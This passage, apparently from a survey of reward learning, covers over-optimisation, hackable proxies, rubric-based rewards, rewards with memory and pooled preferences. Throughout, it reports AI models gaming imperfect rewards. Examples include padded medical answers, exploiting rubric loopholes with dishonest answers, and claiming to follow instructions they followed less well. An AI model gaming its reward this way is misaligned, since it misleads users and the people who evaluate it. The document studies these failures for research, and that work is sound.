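Suppose demonstrations have shown that the gamble is worth 0 on average at even odds. A judge then compares a win with a loss 100 times and picks the win every time. Because the judge never picks the loss, the comparisons can't show exactly how large the gap in value is, but at a sensitivity of 1 it is very probably at least 3.5. If so, winning is worth at least 1.75 and losing at most −1.75, so with a 90% chance of winning the gamble is worth at least 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4. That is more than the safe option, so the agent should gamble even though nobody knows the exact payoffs.

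Researchers can also narrow the set of possible rewards by assuming something about the reward's form. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of its decisions, so behaviour alone cannot determine the reward. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, behaviour in two environments determined the three weights exactly.

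Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study goals that may change over time, which adds ambiguity at every step. One of their methods assumes that the goal changes as rarely as possible. It works backwards from the end of the behaviour, using one fixed reward for as many steps as it can explain before starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable computing time. Another method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible. In simulated grids, the rewards they recovered transferred better than those from existing methods.

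Such assumptions are only as good as the knowledge behind them. An economist has reasons to think that a firm cares about sales and capital. A general preference for simple reward functions is riskier. For the gamble, it would lead to payoffs of 0 and 0, which is wrong for anyone who likes to win.

### Training creates new situations

The agent's behaviour changes during training even if the environment stays the same. People judge what the policy produces at the time, and further training then moves the policy towards behaviour that no judge has seen. The reward for that behaviour depends on how the reward network extrapolates.

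Suppose people compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and usually preferred the longer one. One reward model learns to add 1 point for every 10 words. Another does the same up to 40 words, then subtracts 1 point for every 10 words beyond that. Both rank every pair in the data the same way. A language model trained on the first might learn to write 400 words, which the first would score at 40 and the second at −32.

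A disagreement like this is a useful warning. But networks with the same design and data may extrapolate in the same wrong way, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the learned reward is right. New human judgements are more reliable. Without them, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent never learned to score.

Training too hard on an imperfect reward is called over-optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe its typical course in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The true reward at first rises along with the proxy, their term for the reward the agent trains on, and then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Ibarz and colleagues had seen this in 2018 with learned rewards in Atari games. Pan and colleagues saw it in 2022 with hand-written proxies, and found that agents gamed the proxy in five of nine settings. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar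 curve for summaries, which labellers judged to be better after a little training against the reward model but worse after a lot.

Better optimisation can cause such a change without warning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that had been a standard test for years. When an improved training method led the robot to cartwheel, it scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Nvidia still faced the problem with its larger language models in 2026.

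The usual defence is to penalise the language model for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old. Suppose the original model gave some bizarre answer one time in a million. A new model that always gives this answer has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With a weight of 0.5 the penalty is 6.9 points, so the reward model would have to overrate the answer by about that much before training favoured it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives a theoretical justification for this kind of penalty. The penalty also discourages rare answers that are brilliant, so a developer who sets the weight high loses some of the good answers reinforcement learning could find.

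### Proxies that can never be gamed

A better proxy would be safe however hard the agent optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy hackable if some policy A has a higher expected return than some policy B under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, increasing the expected return under the proxy never lowers the expected return under the true reward.

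Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is truly worth 1. If the designer forgets the kitchen, the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. This proxy is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A plan that scores higher under the proxy cleans at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, so its true reward is no lower even if it skips the kitchen. If the designer forgets the bedroom as well, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is truly worth 2.

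Small differences in value can cause the same trouble. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5.

The earlier proxy that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable if the robot's policy can involve chance. Suppose policy A cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while policy B cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. This can happen because chance allows the difference in attic cleaning, which the proxy counts, to be as small as the robot likes while the difference in kitchen cleaning stays large.

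Under the theorem, if the agent can choose from all policies, including those that involve chance, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. A proxy that ranks them all equally is useless. If the proxy matches the true reward's ranking, it can differ from the true reward only by shaping, redistribution and scaling, so the two are equivalent in that environment.

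A policy's expected return is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy earns it (with later occasions counting for less). Each reward function is therefore like a tilted plane above a map of these frequencies. Unless two planes tilt in exactly the same direction, or one of them is flat, some small step on the map goes up on one and down on the other, so the same change in policy raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that takes every action some of the time can be changed slightly in any direction. Considering only policies that score near the maximum under the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't rule out these conflicts, because both groups still contain policies that can be changed this way.

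Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that for a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight cleaning plans, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof needs one more condition, which excludes lists that are too simple. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them in the same order as the true reward, rank them in the opposite order or score them equally, and none of these proxies is both useful and different from the true reward.

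The same paper extends the argument to agents that learn in an inaccurate simulator. It calls a simulator exploitable if some policy looks better than another there but is worse in reality. If the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, almost any inaccurate simulator is exploitable, even when the reward is perfect. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not guarantee protection in this case. An inaccurate simulator can therefore do the same kind of damage as a wrong reward when the agent is moved to the real world.

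### Why "hackable" is a low bar

Skalse, Howe and colleagues say that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the loss is very small and training is unlikely ever to find them. The definition also covers harmless cases, in which a policy scores badly under the proxy but would be very good in reality. The researchers give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes that might, in principle, solve climate change instead.

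In the cleaning example, a robot that maximises the proxy of 1, 1 and 0 cleans the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 out of 3, so the result is decent even though the proxy is hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition of hacking that is closer to what people worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

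Suppose the reference policy cleans each room half the time, which is worth 1.5 on average. On its behaviour, the proxy that omits the kitchen has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. Maximising that proxy yields a true reward of at least 2, so there is no hacking. The proxy that counts only the attic still has a correlation of 0.58, but a robot that maximises it may clean only the attic, which is worth 1, less than the reference policy earns. A positive correlation therefore does not guarantee that a proxy is safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this looser definition and proves that, under its assumptions, the rewards it repairs are not hackable.

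Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that because a learned reward is almost certainly hackable in their sense, developers should use it to train a policy in a controlled setting and then test the policy itself before deploying it. This advice holds whichever definition is right. They also acknowledge that, with some care, developers had usually avoided serious hacking in practice.

### Measuring the damage

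The proofs show what can go wrong, and the experiments on transfer use small simulated worlds. To test transfer with real people, researchers could learn a reward from their judgements in one version of a task whose true reward is known, such as the delivery game. They could then train agents on that reward in versions with different odds, layouts and possible outcomes, and measure how much true return each agent loses. They should compare these agents with one that copies the demonstrators' behaviour, since copying beat the reward learned from a single environment in Villin and colleagues' experiments.

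Over-optimisation needs a different measurement. A developer could save a language model at many points during training and have careful judges, who did not supply the training data, compare the saved versions without knowing which is which. This would show when quality peaks while the learned reward is still rising. The developer could then repeat the test with larger models, and with new comparisons collected during training. If new comparisons keep delaying the peak, developers can mostly prevent over-optimisation by paying for enough judgements. If larger models peak sooner even with new comparisons, developers will have to limit how hard they optimise any learned reward.

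## Whether written criteria can replace overall judgement

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tried something between writing a reward in code and learning it from comparisons. For each question, a language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Another model, the judge, checks an answer against each criterion, and the answer's total points are its reward. If this works, it provides a reward that people can read, even for tasks where no program can check the answer.

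### From a list to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained language models this way on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 scientific ones. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes between 7 and 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).
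2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. The judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The formula is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

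One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents for the whole deficit. Correcting it too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The table shows the rubric's criteria in shortened form, with verdicts on two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
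|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why doctors first correct only part of the deficit | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what the deficit means | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

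Answer A gives the right dose but leaves out the working and one explanation. Answer B is thorough but recommends 600 units, four times the reference dose. Each loses 1.0 of the 5.3 available points, so both get a reward of 0.81, and training treats them as equally good. The rubric's original numerical weights (5 for the dose, 3 for the working and 2 for the explanation) also give a tie, so the hand-set weights are not the cause.

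A designer could give the dose criterion more weight, but would then have to decide how many omissions are as bad as a dangerous dose. This is the same difficulty as weighing scuffed walls against dropped forks.

### The case for rubrics

A doctor who reads the table can see why Answer B scored so well and can correct the rubric, whereas a reward model would have given only the number. A rubric also shows which criteria a system keeps failing. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) took the criteria failed by an AI system that reviews scientific papers and gave them to a language model, which used them to rewrite the system's vague one-line instruction. The reviews' average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, about the same as with instructions from an expert (0.82).

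Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer, and can also help when the answer is checkable. A reward based only on the final answer ignores the reasoning, so a model can earn it by luck. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics. It also describes work in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

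The best-known evidence comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who compared their method with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. Their best variant improved on this by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote the scoring criteria, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A smaller experiment shows where the gain on HealthBench comes from. The table gives the trained models' scores.

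| What the judge did | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Read a rubric, then gave an overall rating | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference answer. The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one, so a good part of the apparent benefit of rubrics comes from the expert knowledge in them. Rubrics written by human experts scored 34.8%, about the same as the machine-written ones.

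These experiments make a weaker case because HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics, and the same judge model, GPT-4o mini, did the scoring in both training and testing. A model could therefore score higher by learning what satisfies rubrics or this judge. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems, and the gain there was much smaller.

The best variant kept overall judgement and used the written criteria to inform it. Its judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, weighing the criteria itself instead of using the formula with fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle.

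Later comparisons also favour rubrics. In *ARES* (2026), models trained on the same data averaged 49.5 when rewarded by an overall rating, 51.8 with one general rubric and 52.7 with a rubric for each question. *AMARIS* (2026), which revises its rubrics during training, beat an overall score from the same judge model by 1.2 to 3.9 points on seven benchmarks, although that judge could see reference answers where they existed. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), cites a checklist judge that picked the better answer less often than specialised reward models but produced better models when developers trained on its scores.

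### Extracting criteria from preferences

When there is no reference answer, researchers can try to recover the criteria behind people's choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for pictures. A model that can interpret images is given two pictures, one of which a person preferred, and writes five rubrics that might explain the choice. A separate check tests whether applying each rubric leads to the same choice. The model revises rubrics that fail and discards those that keep failing. A language model then merges the remaining criteria from many pairs into one structured rubric.

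With these rubrics, three judge models agreed with human preferences 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often. The best judge's score rose from 75.1% to 78.9% on one test of generated pictures. The rubrics also made judges less sensitive to the order of the pictures. An image generator trained with the best judge improved from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, but gains on image editing were slight.

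In training, the judge reads the rubric, looks at two new pictures and picks one. The winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one. The criteria are explicit, but the reward still depends on an overall choice. Even if a rubric leads the judge to the same choice a person made, that is weak evidence that it states the person's reason. Someone might have preferred a picture for its colours when it also had the more legible text, and a rubric about text would lead to the same choice.

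Criteria drawn from comparisons may also omit any requirement that both answers meet or both break, as Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. If two essays both ignore a word limit, the limit can't explain why someone preferred one of them. Liu and Wang's system therefore writes its criteria from the instruction alone. When they trained the rubric writer further to match human preferences, its accuracy on preferences rose, but its rubrics became less faithful to the task.

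### What the list leaves out

An answer can meet every criterion and still be bad in a way that nobody listed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a judge that was accurate on individual criteria. A panel of three leading language models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it wasn't.

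On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Someone can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this explanation rests on correlations.

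The judges on the panel were all language models. They agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but this agreement does not show that doctors or patients would share the models' overall preferences.

Rubrics can also reward dishonesty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 questions that cannot be answered from the documents supplied with them, so an honest reply has to point this out. One question asks for the exact probability, without hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. A language model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents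 gave no basis for a number scored 36.

In the main test, 11 language models wrote rubrics without any hint that the questions were unanswerable. Another model read each rubric and wrote an answer to score as highly as possible. A judge scored the model's answer and a prepared honest one, and a verifier checked the model's answer against a key showing which claims the documents support. A rubric failed if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

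On the 150 questions for which all 11 models wrote rubrics, each model's rubrics failed between 8% and 26% of the time. On 45 hard questions, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the failure rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the answer key never failed on those 45, so a good rubric was possible. Asking the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat, but rubrics from the three models tested still failed on 22%, 36% and 49% of the hard questions.

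These rates depend heavily on the verifier. With the same rubrics, answers and scores for the 45 hard questions, one verifier found failures in 33% of cases, another in 67% and a third in 76%. The attacking model could also read the rubric, which a model in training normally can't. But a model in training gets thousands of attempts and learns from every score, so it may still find the same loopholes.

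*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a defence that leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to succeed with a fixed template. This may slow the exploitation of a list of criteria, but it can't add any that the list is missing.

### What adding up hides

When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a model earns the same amount for meeting a criterion however hard it is to meet, so it can raise its reward most easily through the easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

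As expected from these figures, training raised the model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind it trained on, from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

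Rao and Callison-Burch saw a milder version of this when they trained a small model to follow complicated instructions, using about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. Its average score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unresolved. This model's answers became a third shorter, so training on rubrics doesn't always produce padding. The result is weak evidence either way, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model. When a second judge scored fresh answers, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

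One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only when an answer meets the whole group. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. Asking the judge for one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. The paper's full method, which also names a way to fail each group, reached 36.8, well above 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

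Somebody has to judge which requirements belong together, and in the bicarbonate question that judgement can change which answer wins. Suppose one group contains the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning, a second contains the formula and the working, and a third contains the patient's values and the explanation of the deficit. Answer B, the dangerous one, loses the credit for the first group and scores 0.51. Answer A loses the credit for the other two and scores 0.49, so Answer B wins. If the working moves to the third group, Answer A scores 0.68 and wins easily.

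Liu and Wang instead separate hard rules from matters of degree. An answer that meets more hard rules always scores higher, and quality only decides between answers that meet the same number. If the dose were the only hard rule, Answer A would win. But an answer can still make up for breaking one hard rule by meeting another, and somebody has to decide which requirements are hard.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, look for information that is lost when the verdicts on separate criteria are summed. Item response theory comes from the design of exams, where some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. Suppose 90% of good answers and 30% of poor ones meet criterion X, while 95% of good answers and 90% of poor ones meet criterion Y. With equal weights, an answer that meets only X gets the same sum as one that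 meets only Y. But if half of all answers are good, and the two verdicts are independent among good answers and among poor ones, the first answer has a 60% chance of being good and the second has a 13% chance.

Yazdani and colleagues use a continuous scale of quality instead of two classes. A small network estimates from each criterion's text how difficult it is and how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the pattern of verdicts. Across four sets of rubrics, one model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than when trained with a weighted sum. For two other models the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points, and each result comes from a single training run. A clearer benefit was that the method could do about as well as the weighted sum with half the checks, by choosing the most informative criteria.

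The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. It learns how informative each criterion is from the pattern of verdicts, but that pattern doesn't show how much the criterion matters to a patient. If thorough answers often got the bicarbonate dose wrong, a correct dose would look like a poor sign of quality and could count for less.

### How the judge reads each item

A criterion such as "explains the risk clearly" still needs interpretation, and a judge can interpret it badly. At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to check the criteria that a weaker judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

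Stronger judges reduce this problem, but some items remain difficult. *Checking the Checkers* tested 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. *RAR^2* (2026) has the judge read each item several times and drops items with unreliable verdicts, which brought the reward closer to experts' assessments. However, a judge can still misread an item the same way every time, and dropping the items that are hard to judge may remove the one that matters most.

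Some criteria don't need interpretation. Liu and Wang's judge can run a short program to count words or check a format, and did so in 59% of the examples they collected for training. It still has to decide whether an argument is relevant by reading it.

### What has become explicit

Rubrics help by making the list explicit. Someone who read the ivermectin rubric could have noticed the full marks for 0.0% and deleted them. But people or models still use unstated standards to choose the criteria, weigh or group them, and decide whether an answer meets them. When a language model does all of this, it may use standards that no person has examined.

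How well written criteria can replace overall judgement depends on the task. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria capture most of what makes people favour a joke, but much less of what makes them favour a story. A rubric for stories would therefore leave out much of what readers respond to, and training on it would favour the part it includes. On the evidence so far, written criteria are better as an aid to overall judgement than as a replacement for it.

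### A fair comparison

To compare written criteria with overall judgement fairly, researchers should start with one model, one set of prompts and one judge, and change only how the judge produces the reward. One version of the model would train on an overall rating, another on a weighted sum of criteria, and a third on an overall rating given after reading the criteria. The judge would need the same information in all three cases, including any reference answer that the writer of the criteria saw. A fourth version could train on scores from a reward model learned from comparisons that took experts as long to make as the criteria took to write.

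Experts who had never seen the rubrics would then compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They should do this at several points in training, to catch over-optimisation, and for several training runs of each version. They should also compare answers of similar length, so that a preference for long or short answers doesn't decide the result.

Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Gunjal and colleagues changed the reward and controlled for the reference answer, but they measured success mainly with rubrics. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used the same judge to compute three rewards for virtual try-on, where a model edits a photograph to show a person in different clothes. No ideal picture was available for writing the rubric, and a reward based on counting visible errors beat the rubric-based reward on every measure.

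Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both judged answers without rubrics, but each compared a model trained on rubrics with an untrained one. They therefore show that training on rubrics can make answers worse, but they didn't test whether training on overall ratings would have made them better. The second study also shows why human judges are needed, because its two judge models sometimes disagreed. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. They agreed more in medicine, where they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons, and in writing, where both almost always preferred the trained one.

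The comparison has to include training a model on each reward and asking people about its answers, because the judge that agrees best with human preferences may not produce the best model. Liu and Wang found that after training with the most accurate of the rubric-based judges that compare answers in pairs, a model's answers included claims of having followed the instructions but followed them less well than before.

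## Whether there is a single reward to learn

Some goals have no suitable reward function, even when they belong to one person who knows exactly what they want. A group of judges may also have no reward function, even if each member has one. Yet rubrics, reward models and hand-written formulas all reduce success to one number, and the theory of identifiability assumes that people's judgements come from such a number.

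### A task with no reward function

Abel and colleagues considered three ways to state a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories. The rankings may leave some pairs undecided. A reward function captures a list if the acceptable policies all earn the same return and every other policy earns less. It captures a ranking if the returns follow the same order. For each of the three ways, they found tasks that no reward function can capture if the reward depends only on the present step.

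One example works for all three. Suppose a robot serves a drink in the living room and then another in the study, and its owner wants one coffee and one tea, in either order. The rooms are the two states, serving coffee and serving tea are the two actions available in each, and the acceptable policies are the two that serve different drinks in the two rooms. Let c₁ and t₁ be the rewards for coffee and tea in the living room, and c₂ and t₂ the discounted rewards for them in the study.

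| Living room | Study | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Tea | c₁ + t₂ | Yes |
| Tea | Coffee | t₁ + c₂ | Yes |
| Coffee | Coffee | c₁ + c₂ | No |
| Tea | Tea | t₁ + t₂ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to c₁ + t₁ + c₂ + t₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Whatever the four values are, then, at least one unacceptable plan returns as much as one of the acceptable plans, or more. For example, if both acceptable plans returned 10, the unacceptable returns would total 20, so at least one of them would be 10 or more.

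DeepMind (2021) gives a similar example, in which a robot may circle an obstacle clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random lists of acceptable policies for small random environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some lists had no suitable reward function. The share of lists with a suitable reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds such a function or shows that none exists. It treats each requirement as an inequality between sums of rewards, as in the drinks example, and looks for rewards that satisfy them all.

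### Limits, risk and what could happen

Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function. They ask the harder question of whether a reward function can rank all policies correctly.

A single reward function can represent a goal that combines several objectives only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, with no more than one complaint a day on average. Plan A brings 20 trips and one complaint a day, and plan B brings 30 trips and two complaints, so the company prefers A. Now suppose that on half of all days the company instead runs a quiet service, with 5 trips and no complaints. Plan A then averages 12.5 trips and half a complaint a day, while plan B averages 17.5 trips and one complaint. Both are within the limit, so the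 company now prefers B. Under a weighted sum, the quiet days would add the same amount to both plans' scores and could not reverse the preference.

The theorem also rules out a single reward for most goals that put one objective strictly before another, or that judge a plan by its worst score. The drinks example is of the second kind if we score each plan by the lower of its coffee and tea counts, which is 1 for the acceptable plans and 0 for the others. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward functions together can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

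Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Economists model this with a utility that grows more slowly than the money, such as the square root of the amount. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each delivery, and its owner values the total at its square root. The first delivery should then add 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. But a reward that depends only on the present step must be the same for all three if the robot does the same thing each time.

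Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scale, so no reward function can transform the returns nonlinearly and keep the same ranking. The exception is an environment where the agent can reach each state in only one way, because the state then records everything that happened before.

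Other goals are about what could happen. An owner may want a robot always to be able to return to its dock, whether or not it does. The robot may then go through a door only if it can open it from the other side. Someone who knew a building in detail could penalise the places with no way back, but the same penalties could be wrong in another building. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a goal in every environment.

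Most reward-learning algorithms fit an ordinary reward function regardless. Given the taxi manager's choices, such an algorithm would return one weight for trips and one for complaints, and these weights would predict some of those choices incorrectly.

### When a reward must exist

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a reward function to exist. They consider preferences between gambles whose outcomes are histories, meaning everything the agent observes and does. The table gives their five axioms, each with a goal that violates it.

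| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can rank any two gambles or call them equally good | Justice and mercy, if the person won't weigh one against the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both sides changes nothing | The taxi company's limit on complaints |
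| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Safety first, however small the gain in safety |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step | One coffee and one tea |

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for utility. The factor in the fifth is the discount factor for that step and lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward for the present step, with discounts of this kind, gives the same ranking of all gambles as the person's. That reward is unique except for its scale. They also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

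The drinks example breaks the fifth axiom because the owner wants tea in the study after coffee in the living room, but coffee in the study after tea. Tea's advantage over coffee in the study would have to be positive when the first drink was coffee and negative when it was tea. Multiplying a single number by two non-negative factors can't give both a positive and a negative result.

People often break axioms like these in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a consistent goal and still pursue it badly. This defends the idea that a goal can be expressed as a reward, but it helps less with reward learning, where people's choices are the only evidence of what the reward is.

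### Rewards that depend on the past

If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, a reward still exists, provided it can depend on the whole history:

reward for a step = utility of the history with the step − utility of the history without it

In the drinks example, a history with one coffee and one tea can be given a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0. Tea in the study then earns 1 after coffee and 0 after tea, as the owner wants. The robot only has to remember which drink came first. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise describes a ranking of policies that a reward machine (a reward rule with memory) can express but an ordinary reward cannot.

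A reward that depends on the whole history is much harder to learn. Twenty choices between two actions allow more than a million histories, and a fully general reward needs a value for each. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards out of their study partly because they doubted that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

Leike and colleagues' existence argument also uses a history-based reward, which the agent receives as long as its history is acceptable. This reward guarantees that an optimal policy behaves acceptably, but it doesn't rank failures. A robot that served two teas would receive as little reward as one that flooded the kitchen, so the reward gives little guidance about suboptimal policies. Leike and colleagues add that a reward model might lack the capacity to represent such a function, or might generalise wrongly from the data.

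The memory problem largely disappears for chatbots because the state is the whole text so far. A reward model can therefore score a joke according to whether the answer already contains one. Violations of the first four axioms remain a problem, as does the fact that a chatbot has many users.

### Pooling the comparisons of different people

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users like short answers best, then medium ones, then long ones. The other 40% like medium answers best, then long, then short. Nobody makes mistakes. The developer collects comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, doesn't record who made them, and fits a Bradley-Terry model. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for medium answers, 0 for short ones and −1.24 for long ones.

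| Comparison | Users who choose the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short or medium | 60% | 42% |
| Short or long | 60% | 78% |
| Medium or long | 100% | 82% |

The learned order puts medium answers first, then short, then long. Neither group holds this order, and most users would choose a short answer over a medium one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain such results using hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is judging. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of evenly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Here, medium answers win 70% of their comparisons (the average of 40% and 100%), short ones 60% and long ones 20%.

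The order of two options can therefore depend on a third. If the data contained no long answers, short answers would beat medium ones by 60 to 40. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voting theorists have long known about the Borda count. If the majority pretended to like medium answers least, medium answers would win only 40% of their comparisons, and short answers would come first.

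### Comparisons hide how much people care

Medium answers may be a reasonable compromise, but pooling can do harm. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States.

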